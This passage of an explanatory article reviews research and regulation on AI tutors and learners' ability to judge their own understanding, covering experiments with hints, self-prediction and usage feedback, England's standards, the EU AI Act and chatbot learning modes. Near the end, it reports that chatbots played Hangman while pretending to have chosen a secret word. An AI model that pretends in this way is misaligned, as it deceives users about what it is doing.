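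Koch cites one experiment that varied something the AI displayed. Jingshu Li and colleagues (2025) had people make decisions with an AI system that stated how confident it was. People's confidence in their own judgements moved towards the AI's stated confidence, and those who had worked with a highly confident AI remained more confident after they stopped using it. Immediate feedback on whether they had been right reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. People had used the AI's confidence in its own answers to judge theirs. A skill bar shows a learner a number about her own skill, so the students who used such bars to judge what they knew had even more reason to adopt that number.

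## Asking for the learner's judgement first and showing how help was used

If people adopt the confidence that an AI system displays, a tutor could have the learner commit to her own judgement before it displays anything. Alternatively, it could leave the help as it is and show her how she has been using it, so that she can ask herself whether she would have managed alone.

### Deciding before the tutor reveals anything

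Suppose our learner opens 4(x − 1) = 3x + 2. Before displaying a hint, a solution or a skill bar, the tutor asks her to try the equation and say how sure she is of her answer. She writes 4x − 1 = 3x + 2, gets x = 3 and rates her confidence at 80%. The tutor then shows its own working, which begins with 4x − 4. She can now compare her first line with the tutor's, and she has a record of being fairly sure of a wrong answer. If she had seen 4x − 4 first, she might have believed that she would have written it herself.

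To check her understanding as well, the tutor can ask her to predict how many of the next four equations she will get right without help, and then let her try them. A teacher interviewed by Feng and colleagues similarly judged real understanding by whether a student could still cope when the conditions of the problem changed.

The best-known experiment on deciding first comes from outside education. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) borrowed the idea of a "cognitive forcing function" from medicine, where a checklist, a pause or a request to rule out another diagnosis interrupts a doctor's quick judgement. They recruited 199 people online, showed them pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, some of them wrong, and gave estimates of flavour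 and carbohydrates as its reasons.

In two versions of the task, the AI's suggestion and its explanation appeared immediately, and one of these also displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Three other versions were meant to make people think. In the first, people made their own choice before seeing the suggestion and could then change it. In the second, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The sixth version had no AI.

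People followed wrong suggestions significantly less often with the three designs meant to make them think than with those that explained the suggestion at once. They still accepted some bad advice they would have done better without. The main comparison pools the three designs, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from deciding first.

The designs that reduced overreliance most also got the worst ratings, with people finding them harder and liking and trusting them less. Lower trust may be appropriate when some of the advice is wrong, but a school that chooses software by student satisfaction could easily reject the version that works best. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which students preferred passive lessons and thought they learned more from them, but actually learned more from active ones.

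People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited most. This is a problem for tutors, because students who avoid effort are probably the most likely to accept an answer without checking it. They can also make a compulsory attempt without thinking. Our learner could type x = 1 to unlock the solution and enter a rating of 50% for every problem.

Feng and colleagues found that compulsory attempts can also frustrate students who are short of time. Entering only a final answer would hardly slow them down, but having to type every step before checking their work probably would.

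The meal experiment measured decisions made with the AI's advice on the screen, and no one took a nutrition test afterwards. Resisting wrong advice also matters less with a tutor that is nearly always right about school algebra. Any benefit our learner gets from going first would have to come from the practice and from comparing her work and confidence with the result.

### Practice in predicting one's own marks

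Asking people for a prediction does not make it accurate. Maier and colleagues point out that even paying people for accurate self-assessments did not make those assessments more accurate in Fernandes and colleagues' experiments on logical reasoning. In calibration training, people also repeatedly compare their predictions with their results.

Dai (2026), in *Rethinking AI-assisted writing instruction*, tried this with 120 undergraduates studying English in China, who wrote four essays over six weeks. Those in the training first read sample essays of different quality to learn what each mark meant. After writing, they predicted their own mark out of 100 and rated their confidence. They then compared the prediction with the teachers' mark, noted whether they tended to predict too high or too low, and tried to correct for this in the next essay. This took 10 to 15 minutes per essay.

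The students were in four groups of 30. All of them got feedback from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, on their second and third essays but not on the first or last. Some also learned a routine for handling the AI's suggestions, in which they worked out what kind of problem each one addressed, judged whether it was valid, applied it and checked the result.

| Training | Average error in predicted mark | Predictions more than 5 marks too high | Average gain from first to final draft |
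|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.17 | 23.3% | 3.10 |
| Handling AI suggestions | 4.40 | 32.5% | 6.10 |
| Calibration | 2.25 | 5.0% | 4.56 |
| Both | 4.57 | 30.0% | 7.92 |

Students who had only the calibration training predicted their marks far more accurately than anyone else. Students who had both kinds of training did the same calibration exercises but made the largest errors. Dai suggests that the two routines may have competed for attention. That is possible, but a simpler reading is that calibration training had little effect. The average error was 3.4 marks across the two groups that received it, compared with 4.3 across the other two.

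The calibration group had also made smaller errors on the first essay. This difference could be due to chance or to the training itself, which began with that essay. Dai says that calibration training still had the better results after adjusting for the difference, but gives no figures from that analysis. Other figures in the paper are inconsistent. For example, the share of AI suggestions that the group with both kinds of training used effectively is 0.65 in a table and 0.75 in the text.

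Dai's results are too inconsistent to show that the method works, but it remains plausible, and it would be easier to run in algebra, where software can mark an answer immediately. If the results are right, students' work can improve without their self-assessment improving too, because the students whose drafts improved most were the worst at predicting their marks.

### Adding and withdrawing help

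A tutor that requires an attempt needs a plan for learners who can't make one. Good human tutors give more help after a failure and less after a success. Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026) built CoMeT, a programming tutor that applies this rule to one decision at a time (*Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*).

One of its tasks was to write a bus-fare calculator from instructions that left some decisions open, such as whether a passenger travelling at exactly 9:00 pays the peak fare. The tutor first names the decision and points to where the learner could find the answer. If she doesn't use this help, it repeats the question with a specific hint, and then works through a smaller problem with the same structure. If that fails too, it makes this one decision for her and moves on. Whenever she does use the help, the tutor returns to the lightest kind. With 4(x − 1), a tutor might first ask what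 the 4 multiplies, then suggest looking at the −1, then work through an example such as 2(y − 5), and finally give the line 4x − 4.

Hou and colleagues compared CoMeT with an unrestricted assistant and with a tutor that only asked questions unless a learner gave up or stayed stuck for a long time. Each of 131 adults worked on three Python programming tasks, using a different system for each.

| | CoMeT | Unrestricted assistant | Questions only |
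|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 2.98 | 3.34 |
| Frustration, from 1 to 5 | 2.44 | 2.02 | 2.73 |
| Sessions in which the learner asked the tutor to do the writing | 50.4% | 51.1% | 23.7% |
| Lines of code the tutor wrote per session | 25.3 | 15.4 | 4.5 |
| Complete programs the tutor wrote in the chat per session | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.19 |

People reported about as much effort with CoMeT as with the tutor that only asked questions, and less frustration. CoMeT also wrote more code than the assistant that did whatever they asked. Hou and colleagues consider these results compatible, because a learner can make the important decisions and leave the typing to the software. That is a reasonable aim for someone who already knows how to program. Beginners may also need practice in writing the code, and 28 of the participants had no experience of Python.

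The paper reports that CoMeT gave away the full answer in 6.1% of sessions, compared with 16.0% for the tutor that only asked questions and 59.5% for the unrestricted assistant. The 6.1% and the 59.5% measure different things, because for CoMeT and the question-only tutor the figure counts only emergency releases to learners who gave up or stayed stuck. The last row of the table shows that CoMeT wrote about as many complete programs as the unrestricted assistant, though CoMeT's users had probably thought through more of the decisions by then.

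It was difficult to know when to withdraw help. Hou and colleagues examined 515 cases in which CoMeT had reduced its help, and only 282 followed an answer to its question. In other cases, the learner had pasted in a program or just said that everything was fine. To find out whether CoMeT had reduced its help too soon, they measured what share of the remaining decisions it later had to make itself. This share was 30.3% after the learner had explained a decision, 20.4% after the learner had just said that everything was fine (based on only 49 decisions), and 65.0% after the learner had written about something else (based on only 20). They conclude that a tutor should check whether a reply addresses the right decision, and that the amount of detail hardly matters.

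For self-monitoring, that conclusion is risky. A tutor that withdraws help when a learner says "it's fine" has accepted her self-assessment without testing it. She may never ask about that decision again, and the withdrawal would appear in the log as a success whether or not she understood. Participants used the tutors in a single sitting, the analysis covers only those who completed all three tasks, and the experiment did not test what they had learned or how well they could judge it. It also did not address whether help that fades over weeks leaves learners better at monitoring themselves.

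### Feedback on the use of help

CoMeT uses its records of help to decide what to do next, but never shows them to the learner. The Help Tutor gave students feedback based on such records. Roll, Aleven and colleagues added it to the geometry version of the Cognitive Tutor, as they describe in *Improving students' help-seeking skills using metacognitive feedback in an intelligent tutoring system* (2011). The Help Tutor compared each action with a model of good help-seeking and responded at once to apparent mistakes. It advised students to slow down if they clicked through the hints too fast to read them, and to ask for a hint if they kept guessing.

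In a first study with 58 students, the Help Tutor improved how they sought help while working on geometry. A second study, with 67 students, added classroom lessons on help-seeking and practice in self-assessment. Help-seeking improved again, and the improvement lasted through the following month, when the students used the geometry tutor without this support.

But the students did not learn more geometry. They knew more about how to seek help well, but they were no better at doing so when working on paper. *Towards Tutoring Metacognition*, Roll and colleagues' project page, evaluates help-seeking and learning in the subject as separate goals, which matters because a developer who measured only hint requests would have called the Help Tutor a success.

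Perhaps the students needed more time for better habits to affect their geometry. The model may also have been wrong about some of the habits. For instance, going straight to the last hint and studying it as a worked example can be useful, but a model based on reading every hint in order would classify this as a mistake.

Unlike the Help Tutor, which told students what to do, the graph mentioned earlier only displayed what they had done. It reduced gaming without a significant gain in learning. Walonoski and Heffernan (2006), in *Prevention of Off-Task Gaming Behavior in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, intended it to discourage gaming without active intervention by the software. Teachers could also see the graph, so students may have stopped gaming because they felt watched. The paper's reference list includes Jeremy Bentham's writings on the panopticon, a prison designed so that inmates never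 know whether a guard is looking.

### A note after every problem

Maier and colleagues tested a more detailed kind of feedback with a chatbot. In August 2026, 704 adults living in Britain practised ten fraction problems, such as (7/10 − 1/4) ÷ 3/4, and then took a six-problem test without AI. People who had the chatbot during practice knew that the test would measure what they could do without it. By default, the chatbot explained the next step without giving numbers, and it gave the complete answer only if they asked for it outright. Everyone saw the correct solution after each practice problem.

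The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups. One had no AI, one had the chatbot alone, and the other three had the chatbot plus notes on how they were using it, a points system, or both. Under the points system, a correct answer earned 10 points if the person had asked for no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for a partial result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. The points were worth no money.

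A note with three headings appeared after every problem. "How you used the assistant" described what the person had asked for. "What that meant for your practice" might explain that the chatbot had done the working, so the person had practised reading a solution rather than producing one. "Something to notice" raised a point only the person could judge, such as whether they could have named the first step themselves. A bar placed the problem on a scale from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant".

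A language model wrote the notes from the session record. Its instructions ruled out praise, blame, numbers, comments on whether an answer was right, and advice about how much help to request. The researchers feared that such advice would lead people to use the chatbot less just to please the researchers, which would look exactly like the result they hoped for.

| Group | People | Practice problems with a request for the complete answer | Test score |
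|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | | 65% |
| Chatbot alone | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| Chatbot and notes | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| Chatbot and points | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| Chatbot, notes and points | 139 | 10% | 64% |

The main analysis compares everyone who had notes with everyone who had the chatbot but no notes. On average, people with notes offloaded 11.5% of the answers and scored 65.5% on the test, compared with 16.5% and 60% for people without notes.

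Maier and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds ratio for offloading was 0.47, so the notes roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for the complete answer. The odds ratio for the test was 1.51, so the odds of solving a problem were about 50% higher. Both effects look larger than they do in the averages because the statistical model estimates the change for a person with a given tendency to offload, while the averages include the majority, who never asked for a complete answer.

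Neither effect is certain. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.22 to 1.00 for offloading and from 0.98 to 2.33 for the test. The researchers had preregistered their predictions and checked only for effects in the predicted direction. Both results were statistically significant on that basis, but they would have narrowly missed significance under the usual two-sided analysis, which allows for an effect in either direction.

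The points had no significant effect on offloading (odds ratio 0.66) or on test scores (0.76, towards lower scores), but they cut the odds of people asking the chatbot for any help on a problem by about 60%. The notes seemed mainly to reduce repeated offloading. People with notes were about as likely as those with the chatbot alone to ask for at least one complete answer (38% and 39%), but after offloading one problem, they offloaded the next one 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without notes. Their requests for guidance hardly changed.

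The benefit looks smaller when compared with the group that had no AI, which scored 65%, about the same as people who had notes. The chatbot alone was associated with a score three points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the notes may have prevented a small loss, but there is no sign that a chatbot with notes teaches fractions better than practice without one.

Having to ask outright for an answer may have already prevented most of the harm, leaving little for the notes to prevent. In the fraction experiment by Liu, Christian and colleagues described earlier, 61% of people with AI said they used it mainly for answers. In this study, only 39% of people with the chatbot alone ever asked for a complete answer.

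### Better habits without better self-assessment

Before the test, everyone predicted how many of the six problems they would solve, and after each problem they rated their confidence in their answer. Maier and colleagues calculate prediction error as the actual score minus the predicted score, so a positive figure means underconfidence, whereas on the bias measure used earlier it means overconfidence. The predictions in the table are calculated from the average scores and prediction errors.

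| Group | Predicted score out of 6 | Actual score | Prediction error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.0 | 3.9 | +0.93 | 0.75 |
| Chatbot alone | 3.2 | 3.7 | +0.53 | 0.70 |
| Chatbot and notes | 3.4 | 4.0 | +0.60 | 0.75 |
| Chatbot and points | 2.8 | 3.5 | +0.68 | 0.76 |
| Chatbot, notes and points | 3.3 | 3.8 | +0.55 | 0.72 |

Every group did better than it had predicted. The differences between groups in prediction error and AUC were well within what chance could produce. AUC measures how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. The AUC figures exclude the 303 of 704 people who got every answer right or every answer wrong.

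People with the chatbot therefore did not overestimate themselves on average, unlike participants in the experiments by Fernandes and colleagues. They expected a test without help and had seen the correct solution to every practice problem, so they had good reason to be cautious. Help may inflate confidence mainly when nothing reminds people that they will have to work alone.

The notes seem to have changed what people did without making them better judges of what they knew. A learner who reads "The chatbot did the working" about the last problem can respond by doing the next one herself, without having any clearer idea of whether she understands division of fractions. In Nelson and Narens's terms, control improved with no detectable change in monitoring. Better habits may be enough for a learner who will always have such a tutor, but not for one who has to decide on her own when to stop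 revising.

The measures could also have missed an improvement. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in average prediction error, as they can in bias, and individual errors varied widely around these averages. Maier and colleagues report no measure of absolute accuracy. They also did not ask people during practice whether they could have solved a problem without the chatbot, which is the judgement the notes were about.

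It is unclear whether the record of help made the difference. The notes interrupted people after every problem, stated that reading a solution is different from producing one, and invited them to think about their understanding. A general reminder could do the same without any information about the individual. The groups without notes saw nothing in their place, so the pause alone could also explain the difference. The points system was a kind of reminder too, since a line above every practice problem stated how many points people would lose for seeing an answer, and test scores did not rise. But that reminder was about points, and it discouraged asking for help more than it encouraged practice.

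People may also have guessed what the researchers wanted, despite the effort to stay neutral. Someone who keeps seeing her work at the "Mostly the assistant" end of a bar can easily infer which end is better. The language model's instructions were not entirely neutral either, because they forbid favouring any way of working but also describe bringing one's own work to the chatbot to be checked as "exactly the behaviour these notes exist to encourage".

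A fairer test would give one group these notes and another group notes of the same length and tone that contain no personal record, such as "Reading a solution gives less practice than writing one." If both groups offloaded equally little work, the tutor would not need to track learners' requests. If the personal notes worked better, showing learners how they use help would have a benefit beyond that of general notes.

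The experiment took place in one session, with the test straight after practice. The participants were adults, most of whom had presumably learned fractions at school, so the experiment may have measured how well they brushed up an old skill. It also can't show what happens over the hundreds of notes that a student using a tutor every week would see. Even with only nine or so notes, the language model had instructions to vary its wording because people would stop reading notes that all sounded the same.

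Maier and colleagues recommend building such feedback into general-purpose chatbots. In their example, the chatbot tells a student that it has solved five problems of the same type for her that week, names the step she has been leaving to it and offers practice on that step before the exam. Such a message may well be more useful than the notes in the experiment, but the experiment did not test this, because its notes could not contain numbers, mention a future test or suggest what to do next.

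## What regulators require and what tutoring products do

Maier and colleagues gave learners notes on how much of their work they had handed to the chatbot. England's government also wants tutoring software to track this, but to report it to teachers. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) sets out product safety standards for schools and colleges. The department added sections on cognitive development, manipulation and other subjects on 19 January 2026. The standards are guidance, mainly for suppliers, though schools can also use them to choose products.

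### England's standards

By default, a product should not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. It should start with hints or partial steps and add detail gradually. Before explaining anything, it should ask the learner to contribute, such as by trying a first step or describing what she already understands. A full solution should appear only after a "genuine learner attempt", so our learner would have to write something herself before seeing the whole solution to 4(x − 1) = 3x + 2. The standards allow exceptions in specific cases, such as reviewing earlier material. They also call for some friction, or a teacher's approval, before a learner can switch from coaching to a mode that gives full solutions more readily.

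The requirement to try first resembles the designs that reduced overreliance in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. But the learner doesn't have to say how sure she is of her attempt, so she may never find out that she was 80% sure of a wrong answer. The standards also don't define a genuine attempt, so a product might count typing "x = 1" as one. A strict reading of the requirement would rule out Feng and colleagues' answer-first tutor.

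Products should also detect when a learner asks them to do the work. The Department for Education lists four signs: clicking a button to reveal a solution, pasting text into an answer box, accepting an auto-completion that fills in most of the answer, and choosing an option such as "complete this for me". Like other logged actions, these are hard to interpret, since a student who pastes in a paragraph may have written it in another program. Teachers should receive figures on how often learners make such requests, how much of the work the product then does, and how long each learner uses the product.

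The standards don't require products to show learners this record, an estimate of their skills or the reason for a hint. Learners should see an explanation when the product blocks harmful content, a privacy notice in language suited to their age, and a warning when they reach a time limit. Users should also be able to understand the product's decision-making processes, but a supplier could probably meet this standard with a general description of how the product works. Under the children's privacy code that the standards cite, children should know if someone is monitoring them. Our learner might therefore know that her teacher receives a report on her but never read it herself.

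A teacher could pass the report on, perhaps more tactfully than software would, but it would probably reach the learner too late to help her decide whether to try the next equation alone.

The section on manipulation rules out flattery, deception, "absolute, or unjustified confidence", and the use of guilt or fear to motivate learners. The standards do not mention skill bars, but a bar that turns gold after three answers copied from hints arguably conveys unjustified confidence. The section also rules out pressure to conform, such as telling a learner that her peers have already finished a task. That could exclude the persuasive explanation described earlier that tells students how many others have attempted an exercise. These rules would remove some misleading displays, but they don't require tutors to provide informative ones.

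### What the EU AI Act gives learners

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts the heaviest duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Its Annex III lists four in education: deciding on admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. Evaluating outcomes includes doing so to steer the learning process, so the list probably covers a tutor that estimates a pupil's skills and chooses exercises accordingly. A listed system is exempt from the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk, for example because it doesn't materially influence decisions. Systems that profile people can't use this exemption, and a running estimate of a pupil's abilities looks a lot like profiling. A chatbot that explains brackets without assessing anyone would probably fall outside the list.

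Most of the information about a high-risk system goes to its deployer, here the school. The developer has to supply instructions and make the system transparent enough for the school to interpret its output. A school that uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about pupils has to tell those pupils that it does.

Pupils also have a limited right to an explanation. Suppose a school uses a tutor's estimates to move our learner into a lower mathematics class. If the decision affects her significantly and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the school to explain the AI's part in the decision and the decision's main elements. She might learn that her work on brackets counted against her. But the right exists to help people challenge decisions, and it wouldn't entitle her to know why a hint appeared or what her skill bar shows today.

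These rules are not yet in force for high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), moved the start of the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, so it may formally apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are among those postponed, so pupils probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

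*Explainable AI in education* (Bellas, Ooge and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Act does not explicitly require AI to be explainable, and argues for going further. The report was prepared for the European Commission but expresses only its authors' views. It separates the technical problem of building a system whose workings people can inspect from the human problem of giving users an explanation they can understand. An AI that diagnoses a car by matching a clicking sound to a rule can display the rule. A neural network may give an 85% chance that a joint is faulty, but that figure comes from numerical weights that would mean nothing to a mechanic.

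Bellas and colleagues want explanations mainly to help people judge whether an AI system deserves their trust, so that it assists them and doesn't decide for them. A learner can become good at judging the system and still misjudge how well she knows algebra. They also note that education is one of the fields that put explainability first, even when it means using a less accurate model. This priority can go too far, since the exercise recommender that was easiest to explain in Dai and colleagues' comparison made nearly useless predictions. Their claim that most users lack the training to understand explanations is easier to accept, because few of Long and Aleven's students could say what the skills on their bars meant.

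### Learning modes in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each added a mode to their chatbots that guides learners towards an answer, mostly by asking questions. OpenAI is the most explicit about metacognition. Its *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes written instructions that direct ChatGPT to develop "metacognition and self reflection", to manage how much a learner has to take in at once, and to check the learner's knowledge with quizzes.

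In the current version, described in OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, the chatbot may ask what the learner already knows, where she got stuck and what she would try next. Researchers tested these planning and monitoring prompts in older software. Study mode may still give direct answers, and a user can turn it off by deleting an icon from the message box. Universities and other institutions with an eligible ChatGPT Edu account can require it for regular conversations, and parents can schedule "study hours" when a teenager's new conversations start in study mode.

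Claude's Learning mode began as a feature for universities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude for Education* (2025) gives sample questions such as "How would you approach this problem?" and "What evidence supports your conclusion?" Learning mode later became one of the styles users could pick from a menu. Anthropic is now removing that menu, and according to *Styles are moving to skills*, anyone who wants the Learning style has to find it in a directory, install it and activate it in a conversation. Students working the night before a deadline probably won't go through these steps unless they strongly want guidance.

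Google's version, Guided Learning, is turned on with a button in Gemini. *Guided Learning in Gemini* (Heymans, 2025) describes its open-ended questions, step-by-step explanations and interactive quizzes. Outside these learning modes, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't have to withhold solutions, so a school that turned the modes on only when pupils asked would not meet the English standard of withholding solutions by default.

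An informal test in *TeachLM* (2025) found that all three modes gave away answers, missed signs of confusion and tended to ask multiple-choice questions. Such questions matter for self-monitoring because recognising 4x − 4 in a list is easier than producing it. The paper presents a competing approach to building tutors, and the companies have since replaced the models it tested, so the test is weak evidence about today's versions.

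None of the companies, in describing these modes, mentions a skill estimate that learners can inspect or an explanation of why the chatbot chose a question. At launch, OpenAI was exploring goal setting and progress tracking across conversations, but its current help page lists neither. The table compares the rules and the learning modes on the four kinds of transparency.

| What the learner could see | English standards | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Learning modes |
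|---|---|---|---|
| The tutor's estimate of her skills | Not required | Not required | Feedback on quiz answers, but no estimate described |
| The reason for a hint or exercise | Not required | Not required, but she can ask about some serious decisions | None described |
| Reasoning about the problem | Full solution only after an attempt | Not required | Guided steps; the trace depends on the chatbot |
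| Her use of help | Reported to teachers | Not required | None described |

Whether a learner sees the model's reasoning depends on the chatbot and the model and, judging by the companies' descriptions, not on the learning mode. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) tested the ordinary chat products in November 2025 by asking each to think of a secret word and let the user guess its letters. Gemini displayed a summary of its reasoning, Claude kept its reasoning hidden, and ChatGPT produced none for such a simple task. All three played without having chosen a word, but only Gemini's summary revealed this during the game. Visible reasoning can therefore reveal that a chatbot is pretending.

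In a tutor, however, showing the reasoning can defeat the purpose of withholding the answer. Suppose the model solves 4(x − 1) = 3x + 2 in a visible trace and then asks our learner what the 4 multiplies. She can scroll up and read 4x − 4. A developer who follows the English standards would have to hide the trace until she had made an attempt, when she would also have her own work to compare with it. Under the standards, products should also avoid phrases such as "I think" because they suggest that the software is a person, but raw traces are full of such phrases.

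### What the companies have measured

OpenAI tested study mode with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. Some could use one of two versions of study mode, while a control group could use ordinary online resources without AI. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports that students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, but that there was no clear difference in neuroscience. The trial had no group with ordinary ChatGPT, so it can't show whether study mode's questions and hints helped more than direct answers would have.

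OpenAI reported no results on self-monitoring, though it plans to track metacognition in a study of nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18. It defines metacognition as how often and how well learners plan, reflect on and monitor their studying. Software will grade much of this from the students' conversations. This measure is circular, as in earlier studies of prompts, because study mode itself asks learners to reflect. The Estonian study would be more informative if students also predicted their scores on an unaided test.

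Google has stronger evidence on learning. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. Half the classrooms used Guided Learning in about half their lessons for eight weeks, with pupils working in pairs on lessons their teachers had designed. Test scores in these classrooms rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the other classrooms (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). Gemini asked guiding questions in 76.4% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2.1%, which suggests that the mode can withhold answers fairly consistently in a supervised classroom. The results include no measure of how well pupils judged their own understanding.

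A sister trial in India may provide one. Valdes Aspillaga (2025), in *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, registered a plan to study about 4,150 pupils in 100 classrooms, with metacognitive skills, including the ability to evaluate their own understanding, as a secondary outcome. The lessons were due to end in February 2026, and the registry entry, last updated in January 2026, contains no results. Google's *Powering India's Next Generation with the Science of Learning* reports an early finding that pupils were trying to understand the material in nearly three-quarters of conversations. This finding describes what pupils asked for and doesn't measure how accurately they judged their own understanding.

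*Explanations from ChatGPT* (Mousazadeh, 2026), a study from outside the companies, found that ChatGPT's explanations helped intermediate language learners with specific tasks but produced no general gains in metacognitive abilities. Because the study looked at explanations, it doesn't show whether a mode built around questions would do better.

### The dispute over withholding answers

The case for restriction is that learners need practice and will often skip it if they can. Bastani's guarded tutor avoided the loss in test scores that followed practice with an open chatbot. Telling students how to use AI well may not be enough. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review, describes a trial in which 572 students at the University of Nottingham had a short lesson in Esperanto and about 20 minutes of practice. Some had ChatGPT, some had ChatGPT with written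 advice on using it to learn, and some could only browse the web. Neither ChatGPT group scored significantly differently from the browsing group on an unaided exam, and students with ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions.

Maier and colleagues cite research suggesting that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners and make them more dependent on the system. A learner who doesn't know what the 4 multiplies gains little from being asked again. The pupils in Tennessee who wanted answers from Khanmigo mostly stopped using it when it replied with questions.

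The trial in Sierra Leone gives critics some support, because pupils who were already good at mathematics benefited more. A pupil who started one standard deviation above the average gained an estimated 0.45 standard deviations, while one who started equally far below gained about 0.06. The researchers suspect that motivation, reading and digital skills held weaker pupils back. The trial did not include a version of Gemini that gave answers freely, and weaker pupils might have gained just as little from one.

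Some of the disagreement is about how firm the restriction should be. England's standards let hints become more detailed, so a struggling learner doesn't keep getting the same question. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot gave a full answer to anyone who asked for one outright, yet most people never did. A default that people can override may therefore preserve much of their practice while still helping those who are stuck, although adult volunteers in an experiment may be more patient than teenagers doing homework.

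Learners can also get around restrictions, sometimes without leaving the product. OpenAI says that a parent's study hours don't apply to existing conversations, so a teenager could reopen last week's chat and ask for the answer there. A school can close such gaps in its own software, but a pupil can still open another chatbot on her phone.

Evasion also makes the tutor's records less accurate. If our learner gets x = 6 from another chatbot and types it in by hand, none of the four signs of offloading in the English standards appears. The tutor records a genuine attempt and a right answer, raises its estimate of her skill with brackets, and reports to her teacher that she is working independently. If she had asked the tutor for the answer, the log would at least have shown that she needed help. Strict limits on answers could make a skill bar or a record of help less trustworthy, particularly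 for the learners who rely on AI most.

Supporters of feedback on the use of help would keep answers available and show learners which parts of the work they are leaving to the tutor. This keeps more of the evidence about a learner's use of help in one place and lets her decide when she needs a solution. But deciding well is difficult for someone who can't yet tell whether she understands. None of these trials compared a tutor that withholds answers with one that gives them and shows the learner how she uses help, so it is unknown which would leave her better able to judge what she can do alone.
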